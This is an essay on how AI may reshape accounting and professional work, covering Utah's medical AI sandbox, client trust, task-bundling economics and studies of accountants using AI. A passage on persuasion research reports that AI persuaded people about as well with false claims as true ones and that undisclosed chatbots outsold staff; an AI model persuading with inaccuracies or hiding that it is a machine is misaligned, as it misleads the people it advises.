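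In 2024, Utah's legislature created an office that can adjust how existing rules apply to one AI product for a limited time. To grant a waiver, the office has to work with the agency that regulates the profession. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla a twelve-month waiver and bars it from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. A patient who is physically harmed can still sue under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

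The pilot therefore treats each kind of trust separately. The physicians' reviews are meant to provide confidence, and the company's liability provides recourse. The state has suspended the requirement for a licensed signatory, and patients who prefer a human can message a physician at no extra cost. From the second stage on, prescriptions reach patients without a physician's sign-off.

If none of the first 500 patients reviewed has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. The monthly samples are even weaker evidence. If the system issues 500 prescriptions in a month and five are unsuitable, a random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Reviewing every side effect will catch some of the unsuitable prescriptions that the sample misses, but not those where the patient got a cream that did nothing.

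Many physicians objected to an earlier pilot in Utah, in which the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In April the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The campaign group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. Utah kept the programme and later authorised Nolla's, which lets the AI decide more.

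A similar waiver for audits would be harder to evaluate. Acne treatment carries little risk, and any harm usually appears within weeks in the patient who agreed to the treatment. A fraud that an auditor misses may not come to light until years after a twelve-month pilot ends, and the losses fall on lenders who had no say in whether AI did the audit. A state could begin with lower-risk work, such as letting AI issue reports on small companies' accounts that no bank relies on.

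### Whether clients want a human

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that demand for human work could last even if AI did all of it equally well. He expects people to have more real income as AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, and to shift their spending towards what he calls the relational sector. This sector consists of goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them, such as the work of teachers, therapists and craftspeople. He notes that Starbucks reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas per store.

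His experiments concern one part of this preference, the value of having something that others can't have. In work with Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that randomly chosen people would be unable to get it. In a later study with Graelin Mandel, people bidding for art prints valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. Imas suggests that buyers see anything involving AI as reproducible.

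That finding doesn't carry over to accounts. The bank gains nothing from having the only copy of Penrose's balance sheet, and would like it in the same format as every other borrower's. Imas's point about income doesn't transfer easily either. A richer household may want a tailor, but Penrose buys bookkeeping because it needs it to sell kitchens, and an owner whose profits rise has no reason to want more of the bookkeeping done by hand. Accountants are also missing from Imas's list of relational jobs. But he counts a person's judgement, attention and memory as part of the value of relational services, and an owner who is worried about hiring may well value them in an adviser.

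A 2019 experiment helps to separate customers' preference for people from the chatbot's skill. Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. Chatbots that didn't disclose what they were sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though its script was the same. The drop was smaller among customers who had used AI before. Part of the apparent preference for people was therefore low confidence in machines, which experience can change.

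More recent reports point the same way but are less precise. Ravindran and colleagues write that, according to practitioners in Indian finance, fewer customers buy large loans and expensive insurance when AI voice agents replace people, and older customers in particular want a human voice for major decisions. Nobody has published audited figures. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again for disputes and complex cases. Because the problem was the quality of the work, Klarna is an example of lost confidence more than of a preference for people.

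When people don't know whom they are dealing with, AI now persuades them better than skilled humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader. In the first three, the persuader argued for a British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

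AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so warmth alone may not protect advisers.

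But the people in these experiments were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Penrose's controller sees the owner every week and will have to live with the consequences of what she recommends.

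In the experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and how much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. An AI adviser could therefore win an owner's confidence without deserving it, as could a human adviser, though more slowly.

### What a better model could supply

Better models can give clients confidence directly, provided clients can tell that the models are better. Penrose's accountant could redo a tenth of an agent's reconciliations each month, as the Utah physicians will do with prescriptions, and within a year the owner would know the agent's error rate. A similar record for going-concern opinions would take far longer to build, and because AI companies replace their models every few months, the evidence would usually be about an older version.

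Recourse depends much less on the model. It requires a company that accepts liability in its contracts and has enough money or insurance to cover claims. An AI company could offer this for tax returns and business advice under existing law, and better models would make it cheaper by reducing claims. Regulators would need new rules before they could discipline an AI supplier as they do an accountant.

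Luo's results suggest that people become less reluctant to deal with machines as they get used to AI, but a client's attachment to a particular adviser may last much longer.

Only legislators and regulators can remove the requirement for a licensed signatory, however good the models become, but the requirement doesn't stop firms from using AI for much of the other work. Auditing standards make the partner who signs responsible for directing and reviewing an audit, but they don't fix how many hours people must spend on it. Suppose the audit of Penrose takes 120 hours, including ten by the partner. If AI took over 80 of the other 110 hours, the partner would still have to sign, but the firm would need only 40 hours of human work.

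## Why a job is more than a list of tasks

An audit firm can give 80 of its 120 hours to AI only if it can separate that work from the other 40 hours. AI's scores on individual tasks don't show whether the firm can do that. A forecaster who removes every task AI can do from an occupation's list assumes that those tasks can be cleanly separated from the others and that the rest of the job will stay the same. As Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out, the remaining tasks may expand once some disappear, and new ones may replace the old.

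*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job made up of two tasks. AI can help with one task while a person still does both, or it can do that task alone and leave the other to the person. The outcome depends on how much it costs to split the tasks. In a weak bundle, where the cost is low, AI takes over one task and the person's job narrows. If the cost is high, the job is a strong bundle, and AI improves the person's work without replacing her. She also keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

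### When splitting a job pays

Consider an accountant who prepares a small company's annual accounts and then advises the owner. Without AI she needs ten hours, six for the accounts and four for the advice. With AI assistance the accounts take her two hours, so the whole job takes six. If AI prepares the accounts alone, she needs four hours for the advice plus a hand-off, in which she learns what the AI did, checks it, and picks up what she would have known if she had prepared the accounts herself. If the hand-off takes h hours, splitting the job saves time when

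4 + h < 6

so the hand-off has to take less than two hours. This ignores the price of AI. If the accountant's time costs $80 an hour and the AI costs $40 more when it works alone than when it assists her, the hand-off has to take less than an hour and a half.

Better AI doesn't always strengthen the case for splitting up a job. If AI assistance improves until the accounts take an accountant one hour instead of two, she can do the whole job in five hours, so splitting it saves her time only if the hand-off takes less than an hour. An employer therefore needs to know how quickly hand-offs are getting shorter as well as how good AI is at preparing accounts.

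Keeping the two tasks together also doesn't keep the same number of accountants in work. A practice with 300 such clients needs 3,000 hours a year without AI, 1,800 with AI assistance, and 1,500 if it splits the job with a one-hour hand-off. Most of the fall comes from assistance, which leaves the bundle intact. Whether the practice employs fewer people then depends on how much extra work a lower price brings in. Suppose the fee falls in proportion to the hours, to 60% of its old level, and that the price elasticity of demand is ε, meaning that a 1% price cut brings in about ε% more work. Total hours change by a factor of

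0.6^(1−ε)

If the elasticity of demand, ε, is 0.5, hours fall to 77% of the old total. They stay the same if ε is 1 and rise to 129% if it is 1.5. A company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap they become, so demand for them is probably inelastic, with ε below 1. But owners might buy much more advice if it cost less. In Garicano and colleagues' model, AI begins to replace weak-bundle workers in the usual way only once demand for the product is inelastic enough.

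### What makes a bundle strong

Garicano writes in Silicon Continent that a job can be costly to split when nobody can predict what a customer will need, when doing one task makes a person better at another, or when nobody can tell who caused a result.

If demand is unpredictable, an employer can't send each piece of work to the right worker in advance. Yanhui Wu spent time at a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed people to recognise what customers weren't saying outright and to prevent conversations that could end up on social media. One of its senior managers said separating this work from routine calls would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and would cost too much.

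Penrose Kitchens would face the same problem if AI answered customers' calls about their bills. Suppose a routine call takes the clerk five minutes, and a call that turns into a dispute takes her 15 minutes longer if AI answered first, because she has to go over the same details again. If 10 of 100 calls become disputes, the AI saves her 450 minutes on routine calls and adds 150 on disputes. If 25 do, it saves her 375 minutes and adds 375. An AI system that could recognise a dispute from the customer's first sentence would avoid most of the added time, and there would be much less reason for one person to handle both kinds of call.

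Doing one task can help a person do another better. Garicano's example is a radiologist, who reads a scan better after talking to the patient and reviewing the clinical record. In accounting, someone who prepares the accounts herself learns things that help her advise the owner. Some of this knowledge is easy to pass on. An adviser could have learned from a one-line note that Penrose's clerk had entered a timber invoice twice. Vaguer knowledge, such as which supplier's paperwork is usually a mess, is harder to pass on. But much of the preparation, such as matching 12,000 card payments to receipts, helps few people give better advice.

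Radiology is also a popular test of the argument. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and that by 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to the variety of real cases and to liability, which keep a person involved in each case. But the example can't show that radiologists were protected because their tasks are hard to separate. If the models were unreliable outside the benchmarks, hospitals would have kept their radiologists even if reading scans were easy to separate from the rest of the job.

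The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz pointed out that when several inputs jointly produce something, it is hard to measure what each contributed. If AI drafts the accounts, a person signs them and they turn out to be wrong, the bank will want someone to blame. That is a good reason to make one party answerable for the whole job, but the party can be a firm, as it was when Deloitte refunded part of its fee. It is a weaker reason to have one person do both tasks. Accounting software can also log which entries the AI made and which a person changed, so it may be easier to tell whether a person or an AI system made an error than to tell which of two clerks did. Errors in advice are harder to trace. If Penrose's owner hires too many fitters, she may never know whether the mistake was in the accounts or the advice.

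None of these reasons depends on how difficult the work is. According to *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026), the three economists argue in their new book that the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, are the most likely to survive AI. On this view, a difficult lease classification with a complete file is more exposed to AI than an easy but unpredictable phone call.

### Clerks and accountants

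Garicano applies the distinction to accounting in Silicon Continent. He considers the clerk's job of recording transactions and reconciling ledgers a weak bundle. He considers the accountant's job a strong one because she interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit that banks and regulators rely on, and bears the legal risk. He points to official projections that the number of accountants will grow while the number of clerks falls.

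This sorting fits the clerk's typical task better than it fits her whole job. Penrose's clerk could enter the bank's fee on her own but needed the workshop manager to explain his $575 card payment. She also chases customers who haven't paid. Her job therefore mixes well-defined tasks with stakeholder work, and she can't predict which of the two a bank entry will involve. Her bundle of tasks is still weak, mainly because the hand-off is so short. An AI system can reconcile the entries that need no explanation and list questions about the rest, and anyone who sees a date, an amount and a shop's name can ask the workshop manager what he bought.

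Garicano's accountant, however, combines the jobs of several people. In Penrose's audit, the partner who signs worked only ten of the 120 hours, and most of the staff who worked the rest will never sign an audit opinion. Audit firms divided this work long ago, and the junior who tests the invoices already hands the results to the partner for review in the working papers that auditing standards require. An AI system that produces the same papers can take the junior's place without much reorganisation. Preparing simple tax returns in bulk is similar. The strong bundles are the jobs of people such as the partner, the controller and the adviser with her own clients, and many people with the title of accountant hold none of these jobs.

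Some people in an occupation may do well even where its bundle is weak. Travel agents lost most of their booking work once customers could easily book online, and their employment is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who remained began to charge planning fees and sell personalised trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. A reader objected in the comments on Silicon Continent that the average could have risen because the lowest-paid agents left, and that even the survivors might have earned more without online booking. The earnings figures can't rule out either possibility.

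### Expert and inexpert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers an explanation for why an occupation might shrink while its pay rises, and accounting clerks are one of its main examples. In the paper's model, a worker can do any task up to her own level of expertise but none above it, and everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines don't. The paper supports the second assumption with the example of travel expenses, which most professionals claim for themselves because only the traveller knows why she spent the money. Penrose's workshop manager and his $575 are a similar case.

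If a machine takes an occupation's least expert tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If a machine takes the most expert tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, who also lost many routine tasks to computers. The accounting clerks were left with more problem-solving, while the inventory clerks were left with more counting, stocking and weighing. Their fortunes diverged, as these US figures show, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

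| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the official task descriptions of 303 occupations in the late 1970s and 2018, using software that compares text by meaning to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field, such as engineering or plumbing. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones tended to rise in pay and shrink in employment relative to others. Losing expert tasks had the opposite effects. Apart from these changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow in employment.

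So pay can rise for the clerks who stay even when the bundle is weak. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of clerks may instead have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping. The difference matters to someone who wants to become a clerk. Training will help her if too few people qualify, but it probably won't if employers need fewer clerks.

The same model makes accountants' future less certain than the usual forecast that they will move into advisory work suggests. Accounting software took over clerks' simplest tasks, but AI can also take over some of accountants' most expert ones. AI models found the estimate that the evidence supported in most of the audit cases described earlier, though they are less reliable at asking questions when they should. If AI takes the technical work and people keep the phone calls, more people will be able to do the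 job and its pay should fall. Autor and Thompson treat greeting customers as something almost any worker can do, and asking a colleague what he bought isn't much harder. Persuading Penrose's owner to show her bank a loss takes more skill and some understanding of consignment sales. The pay in stakeholder work will depend on which of these tasks it mostly resembles.

### How a senior job can absorb a junior one

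Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks why employers group tasks into particular jobs. In his model, a job's most expert task sets its wage, so an employer who adds simpler tasks to the job pays expert rates for them. If the employer gives those tasks to someone else, each worker who receives the work has to reconstruct what happened before. Employers set job boundaries by balancing the higher wages against this extra work.

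Suppose Penrose's controller costs $60 an hour and its clerk $25, and that either could do the ten hours of reconciliation each month. If the clerk does it, the controller needs three hours, worth $180, to work out what the clerk did before she can use the results. AI then reduces the ten hours to three:

| Situation | Controller does the work | Clerk does the work and the controller catches up |
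|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $600 | $250 + $180 = $430 |
| AI cuts the work to three hours | $180 | $75 + $180 = $255 |
| AI also cuts the catching-up to one hour | $180 | $75 + $60 = $135 |

Without AI, it is cheaper to employ the clerk. Once AI has shortened the work, the controller can do it herself for less than it costs to use the clerk, even though she earns more than twice as much. Gans's model has the same result, in that the protection a job gets from bundling tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. Losing junior roles could also be bad for the profession's future, because people usually become controllers after years in those roles.

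In the last row, AI also explains the work well enough for the controller to catch up in an hour, and using the clerk becomes cheaper again. Three hours a month isn't a job, so the clerk would probably have to work for several companies. Gans finds that AI can regroup tasks into different jobs by reducing the loss of context, without automating anything. When AI does automate part of a job, the effect depends on how the machine connects to the work. A machine with a standardised interface, such as a bank feed that delivers every transaction in the same format, splits the job. A machine that needs its operator's knowledge of the context, such as an agent that has to be told about each supplier's habits, can widen a mid-level job instead.

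Gans also warned in an earlier version of the paper that studies relating wages to AI exposure can be wrong in either direction if they ignore how employers redesign jobs.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of such redesign from job postings on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Postings related to AI included slightly more tasks than others, and more often combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI. Fixed-price budgets for AI-related postings were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same type of work and the same month. Accounting and bookkeeping's share of all postings fell by 0.16 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, to 3.8%, too small a change to mean much. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI-related work looks valuable.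 The evidence also has limited relevance to permanent jobs, because anyone who hires a freelancer has already separated the work from the rest of the business.

### Chains of tasks

The order of tasks also affects which of them an employer should give to AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person checking only the last.

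If each attempt takes a person t minutes to request and check, and AI succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q, because she has to try again after every failure. In a chain she spends the checking time of the last step only, but every step has to succeed:

expected time = t_last / (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n)

Demirer and colleagues work through an example with three steps. They give no units or subject, but at Penrose the steps could be matching the month's bills to deliveries, deciding how to treat the unusual ones, and drafting a report, with times in minutes:

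| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match bills to deliveries | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Treat unusual bills | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the fastest split is for the accountant to match the bills and decide how to treat the unusual ones, and for AI to draft the report, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. If AI does all three steps in a row, it succeeds in 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 26% of attempts. At 4 minutes per attempt, the expected time is 4 / 0.2565 = 15.6 minutes. This is faster overall even though the accountant decides how to treat the unusual bills almost twice as fast as AI does. If she did that step herself, she would also have to match the bills or check AI's matching, which takes 25 minutes.

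The model assumes that a four-minute check of the report reveals any mistake in the earlier steps. That is optimistic for accounting, because a report can look tidy even if an invoice was entered twice. If a proper check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would no longer save time. The model also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, whereas models in the APEX-Accounting test tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. If a model that failed once always failed, the accountant would check one attempt and, 74% of the time, go back to the 35.4-minute method. Her expected time would be about 30 minutes, a saving of 14% instead of 56%.

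AI may be able to do half the steps in a process and still save no time if those steps aren't next to each other. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI is fairly good at two of four steps. Each of the two takes a person eight minutes by hand. An attempt with AI takes six minutes and succeeds 70% of the time, so the expected time is 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 minutes, which is slower than doing the step by hand. If the two steps are consecutive, AI can do both in one attempt, with an expected time of 6 / 0.7² = 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. If a step that AI does badly comes between them, it is faster for the person to do all four steps by hand.

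For Penrose, this means the timing of stakeholder work may matter as much as the amount. A missing receipt, a supervisor who hasn't reported a freelancer's days and a question about a customer's contract can each interrupt the close at a different point. If an accountant collected all the answers before starting, AI could do more steps without interruption. But some questions arise only once the draft accounts look odd.

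To see whether employers use AI in this way, Demirer and colleagues combined the US government's list of tasks in each occupation with ratings of AI exposure and data on how people use Claude, and had a language model put the tasks in order. Runs of consecutive tasks done with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than in random rearrangements of the same data. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, a task was about four to six percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was, after adjustments for the type of occupation or activity. That is a large difference, since people used AI for only 13% of tasks overall.

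Demirer and colleagues also checked business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order themselves. Where the steps exposed to AI were more scattered, a smaller share of steps was done with AI. In the occupational data, this relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. All these results are associations, and Demirer and colleagues don't claim to show causes. A run of tasks done with AI also doesn't prove that people checked only the end of it. The average run is 1.45 tasks, so most are still very short.

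### If hand-offs become cheap

All of these theories depend on the time and effort it takes to pass work from one worker to another, and AI could reduce both. A reader made this objection to Garicano on Silicon Continent, arguing that a bundle is strong only "until separability becomes cheap". An AI system that remembered context between sessions and could handle unpredictable requests would make tasks easy to separate. In the example of the accountant and her adviser's work, the two tasks stay together because the hand-off takes three hours. If the AI recorded the reason for every entry and could answer her questions about it, the hand-off might take half an hour, and splitting the job would save an hour and a half per client.

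Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model a more general version of this possibility. They distinguish competence, which is how good workers are at tasks, from coordination, which governs how productivity changes as an organisation grows. People have limited attention, lose details when they pass work on, and pursue their own careers. Copies of one AI model could in principle pass each other their complete working state and share a single objective. In the paper's illustrative economy, the most productive size for a firm is

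1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination of its workers. At c = 0.75 the best size is six workers, and at c = 0.95 it is 34. Once c exceeds 1, a bigger firm is always more productive per worker.

Who loses out depends on which AI ability improves. If AI becomes better than any person at the tasks but coordinates no better than before, human coordinators earn more than specialists in the example, though both earn far less than they did without AI. If AI becomes very good at coordination, the specialists all keep working and some coordinators lose their jobs. Penrose's controller is closer to a coordinator than a specialist, so the coordination that makes her bundle strong now could leave her more exposed if AI learns to do it well. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts.

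They also think current AI systems coordinate badly. They cite 2025 studies in which groups of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks in several benchmark workflows, and adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. Newer models are probably better at this, but Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

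Even perfect coordination between AI systems wouldn't help the accountant catch up on what they had done, and it would make it easier for AI to take over the advice too. Her bundle of tasks protects her because she can do both and the AI can do only one. If AI could advise the owner as well as she does, avoiding a hand-off would become a reason to leave her out, much as AI takes over the unusual bills in Demirer and colleagues' chain. The effort of handing work over keeps tasks together, but it doesn't determine whether a person or an AI system does them.

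Garicano concedes much of this. According to Markus' Academy's summary of his July talk, he said the real threat to workers is unbundling, not automation. If coordination costs fall, AI will do more of the tasks and only "shells" of jobs will remain. More people will be able to do those jobs, so workers will lose the extra pay that came from their scarcity. He also said there is little good research on which bundles will survive, though he expects them to combine strong cognitive and social skills. He falls back on the argument that somebody has to hold authority and answer for decisions. But that could protect far fewer people, since one partner can answer for a great deal of work done by AI.

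Another reply, from Garicano's 2025 paper, is that cheaper hand-offs also create work. His "packaging cost" is the cost of turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, including specifying the job, supplying the data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for. If this cost is lower than the value AI produces, firms keep creating tasks until computing power becomes scarce, and people can then earn money by using less of it. For example, if AI produces 80 cents of value per task and packaging costs 30 cents, the remaining 50 cents goes to computing power. If packaging costs 80 cents or more, firms stop creating tasks, AI fills the existing ones, and less skilled people lose their work.

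Small companies that can't afford an accountant's advice today might well buy it if packaging their records for an AI system became cheap. But the model implies only that wages stay above zero, so an accountant who lost the advisory half of her job could still earn much less than she does now.

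## What has happened to accounting work so far

Official job counts don't yet show a collapse in accounting jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the United States to fall by 6% between 2025 and 2035. Its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, show the number of accountants and auditors growing by 5%. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* gives the job numbers behind the 5% figure.

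| Occupation | Jobs at the start | Jobs ten years later | Change | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks (2025–35) | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −85,600 | 144,100 |
| Accountants and auditors (2024–34) | 1,579,800 | 1,652,600 | +72,800 | 124,200 |

The bureau expects fewer clerks because software lets fewer people do the same work. But the decline is about 8,600 jobs a year, while retirements and moves to other occupations open about 144,100 clerk jobs a year. Employers could shrink the occupation at that rate without laying anyone off. The 2025 count is far above the 1.11 million clerks that Autor and Thompson give for 2018, but the two figures probably cover different groups of workers, so the difference isn't evidence of a recovery.

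*The top-growing jobs in the country* (Axios, 2026) reports that the bureau expects office and administrative support, the group that includes clerks, to lose 752,100 jobs over the decade, partly because of automation and AI. The bureau expects professional, scientific and technical services, which includes accounting firms, to gain 926,700 jobs, partly because of demand for AI. Accountants' median pay was $83,680 in May 2025, up 2.4% from a year earlier, which roughly matched inflation.

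According to a presentation of its methods, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used AI exposure scores to choose which occupations to research, then built the findings into these projections "conservatively". The projections are poor evidence against Suleyman's forecast because they assume that change will be gradual.

*How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* (Runyon, 2026) gives much gloomier figures: the United States has 340,000 fewer accountants than in 2019, and the profession has lost more than a third of its licensed workforce. If 340,000 is more than a third, there were at most about a million accountants in 2019. The bureau counted 1.58 million in 2024, so Runyon's figure either covers a narrower group or is wrong.

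### Accountants who use AI

Job counts can stay steady while the work itself changes. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied this change in a paper since published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies, using data from a firm that sells AI accounting software. The accountants reported which clients they saw, their billable hours, how they divided their time and how they used AI over three consecutive working weeks, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI’s impact on CPAs*. About a tenth of them used AI daily and another tenth had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

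*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, dates the surveys to November 2024 and March 2025. Accountants who used AI differed from those who didn't in several ways:

| Measure | Difference for accountants who used AI |
|---|---|
| Clients supported each week | 55% more |
| Billable hours | 21% more |
| Share of time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points less for extensive users, about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week |
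| Month-end close | 7.5 days sooner |
| Number of different accounts in the ledger | 12% more |

Accountants in the study took an average of 21.6 days to close a month's books. Taking 7.5 days off that average would bring it down to about 14, so Penrose Kitchens would have its March results on 14 April instead of 22 April. This is a large improvement for a tool that frees about 3.5 hours a week, especially as much of a close is waiting for other people. AI might shorten the waiting by flagging problems earlier, or the accountants who adopted it might have had better organised clients to begin with.

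The client figure is the easiest to misread. The paper also found no significant difference in the number of unique clients overall, as CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* mentions in passing. An accountant with 20 clients who goes from working on ten of them each week to 15 or 16 supports about 55% more clients a week without gaining any. Her clients may well benefit from quicker answers, but the practice doesn't have 55% more business.

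If AI users support 55% more clients a week and bill 21% more hours, they bill about 22% fewer hours per client each week. Faster work could explain part of that drop, but AI users could also be handling simpler clients or spreading the same work on each client over more weeks. The time figures therefore don't establish a 55% gain in output either.

Most of the comparison is between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't, and existing differences between the two groups could produce a gap. Suppose AI has no effect, and 100 accountants include 50 well-organised ones who each support 16 clients a week and 50 others who each support eight. If 40 of the organised accountants and ten of the others take up AI, the users average 14.4 clients and the non-users average 9.6, so a survey would show AI users supporting 50% more clients. Adjusting for experience or firm size helps only if it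 captures whatever makes some accountants better organised.

The sample is also unusual. Nine of the 277 accountants worked for the software company and nearly all the others used its product, so the study doesn't show how AI affects bookkeepers who have never shown interest in it. The accountants reported their own hours.

Choi and Xie designed an experiment because, as they acknowledged when they registered it as *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the accounting firms in their data had chosen for themselves whether to use AI. They planned to recruit about 300 accountants, randomly assign 50 to work with AI and 50 to work without it, and survey the rest. In the pilot, the accountants with AI sorted transactions faster and more accurately. This is evidence that AI itself helps with a well-defined task, but it can't confirm the gains in client support or the shorter close, which depend on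 weeks of work with real clients.

Accountants with AI kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed because they used more separate accounts, for example splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. An owner can learn more from such a ledger if the entries are in the right accounts. Models in the Crypto Accounting Bench test often chose the wrong account, so the extra detail may be wrong.

### Who overrules the software

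The software in the study attached a confidence score to its suggestions. Senior accountants stepped in more often when the score was low. Less experienced accountants sometimes accepted low-scoring suggestions anyway and sometimes ignored good ones, according to a passage of the paper quoted by CFO Dive. Both habits reduced their gains from AI.

The difference matters because most of the errors are likely to be among the doubtful entries. Suppose the software sorts 1,000 transactions, marks 900 as confident and gets 99% of those right, and marks 100 as doubtful and gets 60% right. It makes nine errors in the first group and 40 in the second. A senior who rechecks only the doubtful entries, a tenth of the total, and catches nine in ten of their errors leaves 13 mistakes. A junior who accepts everything leaves all 49.

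More experienced accountants tended to give AI more of the most clearly defined work and keep more of the estimates for themselves. An increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for sorting transactions and 3% less for accruals. These differences are modest, and they date from 2024 and early 2025, when the models were much weaker at accounting than they are now. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that accountants then used the tools mainly for bookkeeping, and that audit, tax strategy and valuation were largely untouched. In the survey, 62% of accountants worried about errors by AI and 37% about their job stability.

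### Companies that hired AI specialists

Studies of hiring cover longer periods and far more firms, but they have to infer a firm's use of AI from whom it hires. Jens Böke, Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore and Stephen Glaeser examined more than 76 million job postings from about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023, looking for "AI specialists", whose jobs combine AI skills with accounting work. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *AI and the accounting profession* reports that for each specialist a company hired, it advertised on average about five fewer jobs calling for accounting skills and about two fewer in conventional roles such as auditing and tax.

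Companies with more AI in their accounting also filed annual reports about five days sooner and had lower audit costs, by roughly $425,000 for a typical firm. Profitability, tax rates and the likelihood of restating accounts barely changed. If AI had let companies do accounting badly with fewer people, one would expect more restatements, though some errors take years to surface.

The five missing postings can't be counted as five lost jobs, because companies often fill posts without advertising them and one advertisement can cover several vacancies. If a company moved its accounting to a cheaper centre abroad, hired a specialist to automate the process and stopped advertising for accountants at home, the study would show the same pattern even if the move caused most of the fall. The totals are also small so far, because AI roles made up under 3% of postings in every area of accounting.

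The AI in question came before today's models. Companies had to build machine learning, deep learning and older language-processing software into their accounting systems, and they needed specialists to do it. A finance team can now buy an agent and start using it without hiring anyone. We can therefore learn little about current AI's effect from the effect per specialist, and researchers who keep counting specialists could miss much of the current use.

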